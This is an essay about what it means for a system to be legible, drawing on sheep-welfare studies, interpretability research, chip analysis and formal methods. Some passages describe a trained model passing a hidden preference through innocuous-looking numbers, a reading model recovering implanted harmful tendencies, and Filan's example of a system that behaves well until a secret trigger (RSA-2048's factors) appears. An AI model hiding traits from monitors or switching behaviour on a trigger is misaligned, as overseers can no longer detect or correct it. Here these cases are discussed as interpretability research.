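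A high correlation shows that the groups put the pigs in much the same order, but they may still disagree about how happy the pigs are. If a farmer gives three pigs 5, 7 and 9 for happiness and a city dweller gives them 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, even though the farmer rates each pig as much happier. The experiment's statistical method also shifted and rescaled each observer's scores before comparing them, which removes such differences.

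A later experiment in the Netherlands suggests that the difference is real. Researchers asked 11 pig farmers, 18 animal scientists and 15 city dwellers, most of whom had never visited a pig farm, to rate pigs in videos on a fixed list of 21 words. The farmers rated the pigs' moods more positively than either other group did. So people with different backgrounds might agree about which pig is happier but disagree about whether either is happy. The city dwellers were not obviously the ones who were wrong.

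### Legible to whom

MacIver concludes in *Legibility as a relationship* that legibility is a property of the relationship between a system and whoever is trying to understand it, as the sheep example suggests. He calls a system highly legible if it takes little work to understand. He thinks James C. Scott's account of states and villages mistakenly treats legibility as a property of the village.

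His example is weights and measures. Before governments standardised them, villages and even individual merchants had their own. Each village's measures were as easy to understand as any other's, but translating between them took work, and a government that dealt with all the villages had to do far more of it than two merchants who met every week. The government could also make everyone else change, so the merchants became legible to it, and it had little reason to become legible to them.

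On this view "the sheep is legible" is incomplete in the way that "the farm is nearby" is incomplete. A complete version would be

system S is legible to observer O on question Q, with resources R, at time t.

The example of the ewe shows why each of these should be included. The farmer can answer some questions better than the vet, and the vet can answer others better. Access to a laboratory or a written scale can change what either of them is able to tell. The accepted cause of interdigital dermatitis also changed between 2008 and 2025.

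Philosophers of science had reached similar views. In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, Paul Humphreys defined opacity, the opposite property, relative to an agent and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge about it. It is essentially opaque if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. A long simulation may be essentially opaque to people because nobody could live long enough to follow its steps. For neural networks, the distinction is between what no human understands yet and what no human could understand.

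Humphreys's definition requires knowledge of every relevant element, so if everything about the ewe's body is relevant, she is opaque to the farmer, the vet and every biologist. The definition is more useful if what counts as relevant depends on the question. To judge whether to catch her, the farmer needs to know about her foot and her gait, but not the chemistry of her liver.

Henk de Regt emphasises skill where Humphreys emphasises knowledge. In his view, whether scientists find a theory intelligible depends on the scientists as well as the theory. He and Dennis Dieks proposed a test by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who finds the kinetic theory of gases intelligible can see that heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, because the molecules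 move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. If a student has memorised the equations but can't see this, they know the theory but don't find it intelligible.

De Regt's test is for theories, so applying it to a sheep means extending it somewhat. But it describes the farmer with the dog rather well, since the farmer sees which way the ewe will bolt without working anything out. It also allows that two people can know the same facts but differ in what they can do with them. If legibility depends partly on skill, then training the observer can make a system more legible without changing the system.

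### Observers of AI systems

AI systems have more kinds of observer than sheep do. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sorted them into six roles. In the case of a system that assesses loan applications, the roles would be roughly these:

- creators, who build or own the system
- operators, such as the bank clerk who enters the applicant's details
- executors, the senior staff who decide how the bank uses the system's output
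- decision-subjects, the applicants
- data-subjects, the earlier borrowers whose records the creators used to train the system
- examiners, such as a financial regulator

One person can have several roles. For example, someone planning a drive with a phone app is the app's operator, executor and decision-subject. The boundaries between roles can also be unclear. For a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues list both the patient and the medical professionals as executors, but they call this debatable, because the doctor decides what to recommend and the patient decides whether to accept it.

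The roles matter because people in them have different goals. An engineer wants to understand the loan system well enough to make it more accurate. An applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score, but the lender may prefer to hide this in case applicants game the system. An earlier borrower never sees the system's output, so an explanation of this week's refusals doesn't help them, though information about the training data might. Work that makes a system more legible to one observer can therefore leave it just as obscure to another, or go against a third party's interests.

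An observer's role indicates what they want to know but not what they can understand. The applicant might be a retired statistician, and 15 of the 35 vets in Kaler and Green's sample also looked after a flock. *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, a 2021 paper by Harini Suresh and colleagues, tries to address this by describing people's knowledge separately from their goals. It distinguishes formal knowledge, practical knowledge of how to use something, and knowledge from personal experience. A person can have any of these about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting. In these terms, the vet has formal knowledge of feet and the farmer has personal knowledge of this flock, so we don't have to call one the expert and the other the novice.

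Laypeople have been as easy to overlook in AI research as in sheep research. In *How interpretable is explainable?*, a master's thesis at Delft, Lensen (2023) found many frameworks for assessing how interpretable an AI system's explanations are to experts, but no measure for laypeople. After interviewing 12 experts and surveying more than 200 people, he proposed a framework for laypeople. Its factors included simplicity, completeness and how well an explanation fits what the reader already believes. The last factor is a little worrying, because an explanation that fits the reader's beliefs is easier to take in whether or not those beliefs are true.

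### If everything is legible to somebody

One objection to the relational view is that if everything is legible to somebody in some respect, it seems pointless to call deep learning systems illegible. For example, anyone who has used a chatbot for a week can predict that it will answer a German question in German, so the chatbot is legible to that person in that respect.

The objection applies to the short sentence but not to a complete one. Even when a speaker has specified the question, there may be nobody who can answer it. Nobody can currently say exactly what causes contagious ovine digital dermatitis, so on that question the disease is illegible to every farmer and vet. A claim about neural networks can be just as definite. For example, it might be that no human, with any training and any present tool, can explain how a large language model computes most of its answers. That claim specifies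 the observers, and Cammarata's work on neurons could count as evidence against it. It is also true that most users can't explain how a language model works, but this isn't particular to language models, since most drivers can't explain how a gearbox works.

MacIver also replies that observers differ, but not at random. He compares legibility to attractiveness. People are always attractive or unattractive to someone in particular, but tastes correlate enough that calling somebody attractive is informative. Kaler and Green's clips show a similar pattern. The sheep that almost all the farmers could judge were the ones almost all the specialists could judge, and the same clip divided both groups. So it makes sense to call the sheep with a score of 3 easier to read than the sheep with a score of 1, without specifying the reader.

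This helps only where the correlations exist. They are probably weaker for the ewe's reaction to the dog and the cause of her illness, where the farmer and the vet have different strengths. They may be weak for AI systems too. A user may find a chatbot much easier to use than a spreadsheet full of formulas, while an engineer who has to explain how each one produced its result would much prefer the spreadsheet. Observers can also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, a farmer and a vet might both think a sheep is comfortable when it is hiding its pain.

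### Machines as readers

The observer can be a machine. Tomsett and colleagues expected machines to take over more of the six roles they defined, and machines can already assess pain in sheep. *Comparison between AI and human expert performance in acute pain assessment* (Feighelstein, Luna and colleagues, 2025) used videos of 48 sheep before and after surgery. Four veterinary experts scored the animals' pain from their faces and, separately, from their behaviour. An AI system judged pain from images of the faces.

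The measure was the probability that a method would give a higher pain score to a recording from after surgery than to one from before. The AI system beat the experts' scoring of faces by 0.115, or about 11 or 12 more correct choices in every 100 pairs. Its lead over their scoring of behaviour was only 0.027, which could easily have been chance.

This experiment fixes the observer, the question and the resources, as the complete definition requires, and the resources matter a great deal. From faces alone, the sheep's pain was more legible to the machine than to the vets. Vets who could use the whole animal's behaviour did about as well as the machine, so the pain was legible to them too. The machine may also have been detecting something other than pain, because a sheep may look different after surgery for other reasons, and a system that learned to detect those differences would also score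 well.

McLennan and Mahmoud hope that automatic systems will alert farmers whose flocks are too large to watch closely. Suppose a farmer gets a message that a particular ewe is in pain. The flock is now more legible to the farmer by MacIver's definition, because finding the sick animal takes less work. Nothing has improved in de Regt's terms, because the farmer still can't see pain in a sheep's face and would be no better off than the walker if the system broke down. Legibility depends on the observer in both accounts, but only MacIver's allows the observer's tools to do the understanding.

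AI systems also read other AI systems. Most research from 2025 and 2026 on written reasoning used language models as readers, including Emmons and colleagues' graders and the monitors that OpenAI used to test Astra. These readers differ, as farmers and vets do. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning suited a capable grader better than it suited weaker models. But the text was mostly in ordinary language, and a person could have read it.

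A system would be legible to another AI system but to no human if the AI could reliably answer some question about it that no person could answer from the same material. People could still discover this if they knew the right answers from another source. Feighelstein and colleagues could check the machine's judgements without seeing the pain themselves, because they knew which recordings came after surgery.

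*Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2025) seems to describe a case of this. The researchers gave a language model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, it also came to favour owls. Neither people nor language models that inspected the numbers could reliably find the preference in them, and the effect generally did not carry over to a model with a different origin. The numbers affected the copy, but that doesn't mean it understood them, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it could have said what they contained.

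*Activation Oracles*, by Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues (2025), comes closer to real reading. They trained a language model to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in English. In some tests, the other model had previously been trained to have a piece of knowledge or a harmful tendency that did not appear in the text it was processing. The reading model could recover such information from the activity alone, which to a person is a very long list of numbers. Researchers can recover some of the same information with other tools, so humans can partly interpret the activity too.

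Anyone who relies on a reader like this is in much the same position as the farmer with the pain alarm. The answers are in plain English, but the reader is itself a neural network and may be wrong. Researchers can check it on secrets they planted, but they cannot be sure that it does as well on tendencies nobody planted, which are the ones they would most like to find.

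## At which level: code without microchips, training without the trained network

The LessWrong commenter asked whether code is legible to a professional JavaScript programmer who wrote it but knows nothing about microchips. For most purposes, it is. If a line multiplies 2 by 3, the programmer knows the result will be 6 without knowing which transistors will switch on. Ignorance of a lower level does no harm as long as that level reliably does what the level above requires.

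Sometimes a chip doesn't do what the code specifies. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program at Facebook that decompressed stored files. The program first calculated each file's size and skipped files whose size was zero, since they contained nothing to decompress. Then non-empty files started going missing. Engineers traced the problem to one core, or processing unit, of one machine's chip. The core correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵², but it gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³, and it made the same mistake every time.

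Reading the program could not have revealed this, because the mistake was not in the program. The machine's logs showed no errors either. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers had to translate the program from the language it was written in into the instructions the chip carries out, and their first translation was 430,000 lines long. Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, so most programmers can ignore the possibility, but Facebook has too many machines to do so. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), designers of large systems often assume that a faulty chip will make a program crash. When the program doesn't crash, engineers look for bugs in code that has none.

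So the code is legible to a programmer who asks what it should do, but not to one who asks why it failed on that machine. At first, the engineers didn't know which kind of question they had, because what looked like a problem with a file-handling program turned out to be a problem with a chip.

### The levels of a small program

The best-known way of dividing a system into levels comes from David Marr, who studied vision, and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it takes to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

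In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides things slightly differently, into three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

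Both schemes apply to binary search, a method of finding a name in an alphabetical list. The program looks at the name in the middle. If the name it needs comes later, it discards the first half of the list, and otherwise the second half. It then repeats this with the remaining half. About thirty looks are enough for a billion names. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) includes a 17-line version in Java.

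| What one might know about the program | Marr's level | Creel's form of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| It finds the position of an entry in a sorted list | Computational | None |
| It checks the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats | Algorithmic | Functional |
| Line 6 adds the positions of the two ends and halves the sum | None of its own | Structural |
| On Tuesday it searched 1.6 billion entries on this machine | Implementation | Run |

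Creel has no category for what a program is for. Marr's levels don't include a separate one for code, presumably because he studied vision, and eyes don't run on written code.

The program also has a bug, which Bloch wrote himself. In Java, an ordinary whole number cannot be larger than 2,147,483,647. Suppose the remaining part of the list runs from position 1,200,000,000 to position 1,500,000,000. Their sum is too large, so it wraps round to −1,594,967,296, and the program tries to look at half of that, position −797,483,648, which does not exist. The bug was in Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. A textbook program had the same bug for two decades, although its author had proved the program correct. The textbook author assumed that the line calculated an average, which it does for lists of fewer than about a billion entries.

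Someone who knew only the algorithm would never find this bug, because the algorithm is correct. A person reading the code would probably miss it too, as a generation of programmers did, unless they knew how Java stores numbers and how long the list was. JavaScript stores numbers differently, so the same addition would give the right sum. This supports Creel's claim that a person can have any of the three kinds of transparency without the others.

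Creel sets aside opacity that comes from an observer's lack of training and considers only what skilled people cannot understand. By that standard, the JavaScript programmer's ignorance of microchips is not opacity, because a chip designer could explain the part the programmer doesn't know. Each level from the web page down to the silicon has someone who understands it, even if perhaps no single person understands them all.

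### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether someone with complete information about the lowest level can work out the others. The test used the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and nearly identical to the one in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording recorded the state of every transistor while the simulated chip started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and then analysed the recordings using standard methods from neuroscience.

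Neuroscientists often learn about a part of the brain from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the transistors, forcing each one in turn to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as part of adding two numbers, and only one of the games happened to depend on each of them while it was starting, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude that any of them is specific to Donkey Kong.

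Other methods also found patterns that looked informative. The switching rate of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in a brain, but these were only by-products of the computation. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock signal, and another matched the signal for switching between reading memory and writing to it. Both signals are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

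Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had fallen short because they knew what a good explanation would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers, and then fetches the next one. The adding circuit consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This explanation refers to hardly any individual transistors. The recordings were complete, but the methods described single transistors or averages over many, and none grouped the transistors into adders.

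More data would not have fixed this, because there was no more to collect. Jonas and Kording suggest that it would have helped to control what the chip was doing, for example by making it repeat one calculation, or to know in advance that chips contain adders and look for them. They conclude only that these approaches would not lead a neuroscientist to understand the chip, and leave open whether other approaches could.

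### Is a brain, or a network, like a chip?

Many neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls it "provocative, but misleading". A chip can run many programs, but in a brain "the software is the hardware", and it changes whenever the animal learns. Brains also have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones. They evolved over millions of years, whereas a small team designed the 6502. Sejnowski sees no reason to expect that methods for understanding one will work on the other.

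Jonas and Kording accept that people should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but point out that the chip ought to be easier to study, since it has a few thousand identical parts and always does the same thing in the same circumstances.

Sejnowski's point about software seems to me a strong objection to one experiment and not to the others.

Donkey Kong is stored in a cartridge, so no transistor in the processor could have been specialised for it. In a brain or a trained neural network, the connections hold what the system has learned, so it is at least possible for a part to specialise in one task. But the transistors whose activity tracked the screen's brightness would have been just as misleading in a system with no separate software.

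Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes neural networks as a better test. Their units work more like neurons than transistors do, and researchers can still record and change everything. Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. A researcher who already knows about adders may give a method credit for finding them. With a network, the researcher has to use the method to form a hypothesis, then change the network and check whether the hypothesis predicts the result. Experiments on networks have already cast doubt on one favourite method of neuroscience, looking for single neurons that respond strongly to one thing. Such neurons mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed.

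*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the lesson of the chip to interpretability and dismisses several current methods as maps of correlations. This is unfair to one of them, activation patching, which is an experiment in which researchers replace some of a network's activity with activity from another run and see whether the answer changes. But experiments can mislead too, as when disabling the chip's transistors seemed to find some that were specific to Donkey Kong.

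### Known rules, unreadable products

With the chip, people knew the lowest level and wanted to understand the levels above it. In other cases, people fully understand a rule but not what it produces.

Solomonoff induction is the purest example. It gives each program that fits the data a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so a program of 100 bits counts for 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits. Anyone with a little mathematics can understand this rule. But it favors programs only for being short, and readable code is usually longer than necessary because it keeps separate jobs in separate places. The shortest program might use the same number as a count in one step and as an instruction in the next. Nobody can check how often this happens, since no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program, but the LessWrong writer understandably came to doubt that the result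 would be legible. The writer's replacement, "open to analysis by formal methods", also has trouble with SAT solvers. The rules these programs follow to solve logical puzzles are known, but nobody fully understands which puzzles they can solve quickly.

With neural networks too, people can understand a rule without understanding what it produces. Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one it learns. Engineers write the learning algorithm and know how it works, but they can follow the learned algorithm only as arithmetic.

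In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that we may never understand trained neural networks as well as we understand the code that defines and trains them. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn to understand those lines in an ordinary course. The trained network has millions of weights, and they say that nobody they know feels they grasp how it works.

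Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and nobody has found a short way to say how good a position is. People have written Go instruction books for centuries, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Recognising objects is similar. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires a compact description. If so, a network that knows enough about a complicated world cannot be understood in this way.

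Temperature and pressure are enough to predict the behavior of a gas accurately, even though nobody could describe the position of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording consider whether networks have something like a temperature. They doubt it, because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

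The argument shows more about length than about legibility. An encyclopedia is long because the world is complicated, but anyone can look up balloons in it. A network is harder to read because nobody knows where its entry on balloons is, or whether it has one. A description can also be short but unreadable, as the shortest program in Solomonoff induction may be. Lindsay also disagrees with the pessimists, though cautiously. She thinks it reasonable to expect some description of a network shorter than a list of all its weights and activity, but accepts that it may not be satisfying.

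Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study how brains learn instead of how they work once they have learned. This is good advice for people who build networks, because knowing how to train one network helps them train the next. It is less useful to someone with a question about a particular network. Engineers could use the same code to train one network on photographs of cats and another on X-rays, and they could not tell from the code alone why the second mistook a shadow for a tumour.

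Even the training is not fully understood, although its code is short. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday. For a long time the network had seemed only to memorise its examples, but during the extra training it suddenly became good at new ones. People who understood every line of the code had not expected this. The sudden improvement, now called grokking, usually comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity, which gives some hope that a trained network can be described briefly.

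The gap has narrowed in the seven years since Lillicrap and Kording wrote, but it is still wide. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a small part of what a language model can do, or cover only some of its neurons or some of the prompts it receives.

### Half of AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines a tree search with neural networks, and people can follow only the search. It works through possible continuations, such as black playing here, white replying there and black then capturing two stones. Anyone who knows the rules can follow each continuation on a board. The neural networks pick out promising moves and estimate each player's chance of winning from a given position. These estimates depend on patterns from an enormous number of games, and nobody can trace a particular estimate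 back to those patterns.

AlphaGo's networks influence which moves its search explores, so a complete record of the search would show every move it considered but not why it neglected the others. If the search had more of the computing time and the networks had less, AlphaGo would be easier to follow but would probably play worse.

AlphaGo could also seem more legible than it is. After its networks had already favoured a move, its engineers could have it display three continuations in which that move works out well. A spectator might find these completely convincing. Each would be a legal sequence of good moves, but together they would explain very little about why AlphaGo chose that move over the alternatives.

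### Is a tree legible yet?

People understand a tree well at some levels but not at others. Biologists know in chemical detail how a leaf uses light to make sugar. They also know that evaporation from the leaves pulls water to the top of an oak. A forester can estimate how tall a spruce plantation will be in forty years without knowing any of this.

There is a lot in between that nobody understands. Researchers have read the whole genomes of many trees but don't know what many of the genes do. No one could work out from an acorn's genome where the oak's branches will be, partly because wind, shade and grazing deer also shape the tree, much as training data shape a network.

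So "Is a tree legible?" has no answer until someone says which level they mean. A more specific question often implies the level. "How does a leaf make sugar?" is plainly about chemistry, and for questions like that, the definition in terms of an observer, a question, resources and a time is enough. But "How does a tree work?" and "How does a neural network work?" could be about any level.

The code that trains a neural network is legible, and so is the arithmetic in any single neuron. The claim that neural networks are not legible is most plausible at Marr's algorithmic level, where an explanation would give the steps by which a network gets from a photograph to the word "cat". Jonas and Kording knew there was something to find at that level in their chip, because its designers had put adders there. Nobody designed the steps a trained network follows, so researchers looking for the right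 level at which to describe language models have no such assurance.

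## What a reader who understands can do: predict, explain, repair, prove

Suppose a researcher claims to have found the steps by which a network gets from a photograph to the word "cat". One way to test the claim is to see whether the researcher can now predict the network's output, explain why it gave that output, repair it when it goes wrong, or prove that it will always behave in a certain way. Even with very simple programs, a person can have some of these abilities without the others, so they may not be signs of the same understanding.

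One such program is a decision tree, which reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answers. Suppose a bank uses one to decide on loans. The first question is whether the applicant earns less than £20,000 a year. If so, the bank refuses the loan. If not, the next question is whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. The bank refuses if the answer is yes and lends if it is no. A second bank uses a tree with twenty questions for every applicant. Each answer leads to a different next question, so the tree has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible endings and almost as many questions. A third bank uses a large neural network.

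### Predicting

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. This takes a few seconds with the small tree. A network with a billion weights does about a billion multiplications for each output, which would take a person more than thirty years at one per second.

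The huge tree is less clear-cut. Each decision uses only twenty of its million questions, so a clerk could work one out in a few minutes. But reading the whole tree at one question a second would take twelve days nonstop, and by the end the clerk would have forgotten most of it. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's size and the other on how much calculation a single output takes.

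He also argues that no type of model is inherently transparent, and that a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with ten inputs, five neurons in the middle and one output has only 61 adjustable numbers, so a person with a calculator could work out an output in a few minutes.

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency* objects that a person can simulate a program in this sense only if the program is no better than a person. Anyone who could run a powerful Go search in their head could play as well as the program. Such a search would count as uninterpretable, even though people understand how it works, as they do with AlphaGo's search. The essay proposes a different test called theory simulatability. A person studies the algorithm's source code for a few hours, then has to run the algorithm without it, using pen and blank paper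 and taking as long as necessary. The search passes this test. A large network fails because nobody can memorise its weights or replace them with something shorter.

The huge tree would presumably fail too, since nobody could memorise a million questions. But a clerk who is allowed to keep the tree can predict every decision it makes. So someone who has the source but little time can predict the tree more easily than the search. With plenty of time but no source, they would find the search easier to predict.

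Other researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict, by any method, what it will do on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, take this ability as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs, but it can be a weak sign. If a network tells cats from dogs correctly 99% of the time, anyone who can tell a cat from a dog can predict its output 99% of the time, without knowing anything about networks.

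*ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark that tests whether explanations help one language model predict another's answers to yes-or-no questions, faces the same problem. If the model being predicted is usually right, an "explanation" that just works out the right answer will help with prediction, even if whatever produced it had no access to the model's internals. A predictor can also do well by noticing that a new question resembles an old one. The benchmark therefore uses test questions that differ systematically from the earlier ones, so the predictor has to extrapolate.

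### Explaining

Explaining an output means saying why the system gave it and not another. This is easy for the small tree. It refused the applicant because she had missed a payment, and she would have got the loan if she hadn't.

The huge tree's explanation would be a list of twenty questions and answers. The list would be true and complete, but the applicant still might not know why she was refused. Perhaps she would have been refused whatever she had answered to the last eight questions. To find out which answers made a difference, somebody has to look at the many branches she did not take. So the clerk who can predict any decision may be unable to give a useful explanation of one.

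Lipton's second form of transparency, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. The huge tree may well meet this requirement even though it is too big to take in, since each of its questions could be in plain English. The network with 61 numbers is small enough to take in, but it probably does not meet the requirement, because there may be no good answer to what its third neuron stands for.

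Parts of a model whose meaning seems obvious can also mislead readers. Lipton gives the example of a simple model that predicts who will catch flu by adding up weighted factors. The weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age or a weak immune system. Presumably this is because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated, so if the model leaves out those factors, someone who reads the vaccination weight by itself may conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

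People can also explain an output without showing how the model produced it, which Lipton calls post-hoc interpretability. A system might support a diagnosis by displaying similar tumours that turned out to be malignant, or highlight the parts of a picture that most affect its answer. Post-hoc methods work on otherwise opaque models and need not make them less accurate. Lipton points out that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense, since we explain our decisions without knowing what our neurons are doing.

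This comparison should also make us cautious, because human explanations are often unreliable. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that people attributed to qualities such as "leadership" when the real reason was racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who design explanations to satisfy people may unintentionally produce plausible but misleading ones. The language models that produced coherent arguments for contradictory answers are a more recent example of the same problem.

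Another approach is to explain a network using something simpler that behaves similarly. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes a method by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained networks with a penalty for being hard to approximate with a small decision tree. A person who has the tree gets a rough idea of why the network made a decision, but cannot reproduce its decisions exactly. How much this matters depends on the task. On one of their harder tasks, recognising certain consonants in recorded speech, a network evidently learned something that a decision tree did not. The network scored about 0.95 and the tree about 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

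### Repairing

Repairing a system means removing a fault without creating new ones. Lipton discusses a model that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

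The researchers could see this fault because their model kept the effect of each factor separate and displayed it as a graph. They could then correct the effect of asthma without changing the others. Predicting the model's outputs would not have been enough to find the fault, because someone without medical knowledge could correctly predict that the model would give asthma patients a low risk and not realize that this was wrong.

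In the small loan tree, a repair usually means changing one question or one ending. Changing the decision for one applicant is just as easy in the huge tree, but if the tree treats self-employed people as unemployed, the mistake might affect thousands of endings, and someone would have to find them all. With the neural network, engineers can collect examples of the mistake and train the network further on the right answers. This often works, even though they don't know which weights caused the mistake or which other answers will change. So people can sometimes repair a system they don't understand.

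Daniel Filan, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, wanted a more demanding kind of understanding, which he called mechanistic transparency. He described it in a June 2018 blog post, which CHAI announced in *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018), and later argued for it in *an analytic perspective on ai alignment*. He agreed with a commenter who summarised it as understanding a program's internal structure and how it behaves on arbitrary inputs, rather than knowing why it did something on one particular input.

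Filan cares about arbitrary inputs because developers cannot test every input a system will receive. One of his examples is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors were unknown when he wrote. A system would never see the correct factors during training but might see them after release, and in principle it could behave well until then and differently afterwards. Developers could not test for this, because they would not know the factors either. Somebody who understood the program's structure might find the part that checks for the factors.

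The commenter tested the idea on a list of algorithms. Those that seemed mechanistically transparent were

- a small decision tree
- minimax, a method for games such as chess that picks the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies
- quicksort, which sorts a list by splitting it into smaller and larger entries and then sorting each part in the same way
- a program that explicitly calculates which action is best according to a simple, understandable measure of value.

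Those that seemed interpretable but not necessarily mechanistically transparent were

- a large decision tree
- a program that classifies each point on a flat map by looking at the nearest known points
- a human who shows their work in an exam.

Filan thought this division was about right, depending on how large the decision tree was, though he would not say whether everything on the second list was interpretable. The items on the first list are all short, and knowing the rule lets you predict what will happen in any case. With the map, anyone can see why a point got its label, but the label depends on the known points as well as the rule.

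The commenter also asked which kind of transparency is more useful for finding mistakes. Suppose a human chess player explains that she moved her queen forward to be more aggressive and hopes to bring in a bishop next. A minimax program's explanation of its own move is that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and this one had the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the human's answer was better for finding mistakes in chess and would help another player give her advice, while the program's answer was better for finding mistakes in its method of thinking. The program's answer also applied to other positions, was less likely to be made up, and suggested a direct improvement, looking further ahead. The two explanations therefore make different repairs possible, and neither player is simply more legible than the other.

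Another commenter doubted that mechanistic transparency was achievable. This commenter had a lot of training in computer science but did not understand a laptop mechanistically, even though engineers design laptops to be understandable and good textbooks explain them. Filan replied that he wanted systems to be transparent only to their developers. The commenter said they would still be shocked to meet anyone who could follow how a laptop loads a website, down to the gates on its chips.

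The commenter also pointed out that programmers presumably understand the code they write, and it still has bugs, as Bloch's binary search did. So I doubt that understanding a mechanism will be enough to guarantee good behaviour. A guarantee requires a proof, and even a proof can rest on a false assumption, as the textbook proof of binary search did.

### Proving

The LessWrong writer's proposed replacement for "legible" requires formal methods that show what a system can or can't do. Formal methods are techniques for proving statements about programs, usually with a computer's help. An advantage is that a proof covers every input, including those nobody has thought of.

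Anyone can prove by eye that the small loan tree never lends to a person who has missed a payment. A computer could check this for all 1,048,576 endings of the huge tree in well under a minute. The huge tree is therefore very legible by this definition, although someone with the proof might have no idea why the tree treats self-employed people as it does.

The definition also excludes some programs that are easy to read. A short program could search the positive whole numbers for a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and n is greater than 2, and stop if it finds one. A schoolchild could follow every step. But proving that the program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians failed to do for more than 350 years, until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. His proof answered a question about the program, but it would be odd to say that it made the program legible.

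SAT solvers were the example that worried the writer. They take a logical formula and look for values of its variables that make it true. Suppose the formula requires that A or B is true, that C is true if A is, and that B and C are not both true. One solution is to make A and C true and B false. Three variables have only eight possible combinations, but 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers can still handle many practical problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. They guess a value, work out what follows from it, and record the cause of any contradiction to avoid repeating it.

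SAT solvers seem to exploit some structure in practical problems, but researchers cannot reliably tell from a formula how long a solver will take. There are formulas with only a few hundred variables that no solver can solve in practice. A definition of legibility that excluded SAT solvers for these reasons would be awkward, because they are a standard tool of formal methods.

Whether it excludes them depends on what a solver "can do" means. If it means giving only correct answers, SAT solvers do very well. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by putting the values into the formula. When it reports that there is none, many solvers produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. If "can do" means finishing within an hour, formal methods can't show much in general. So the same solver is legible with respect to the correctness of its answers but not its running time.

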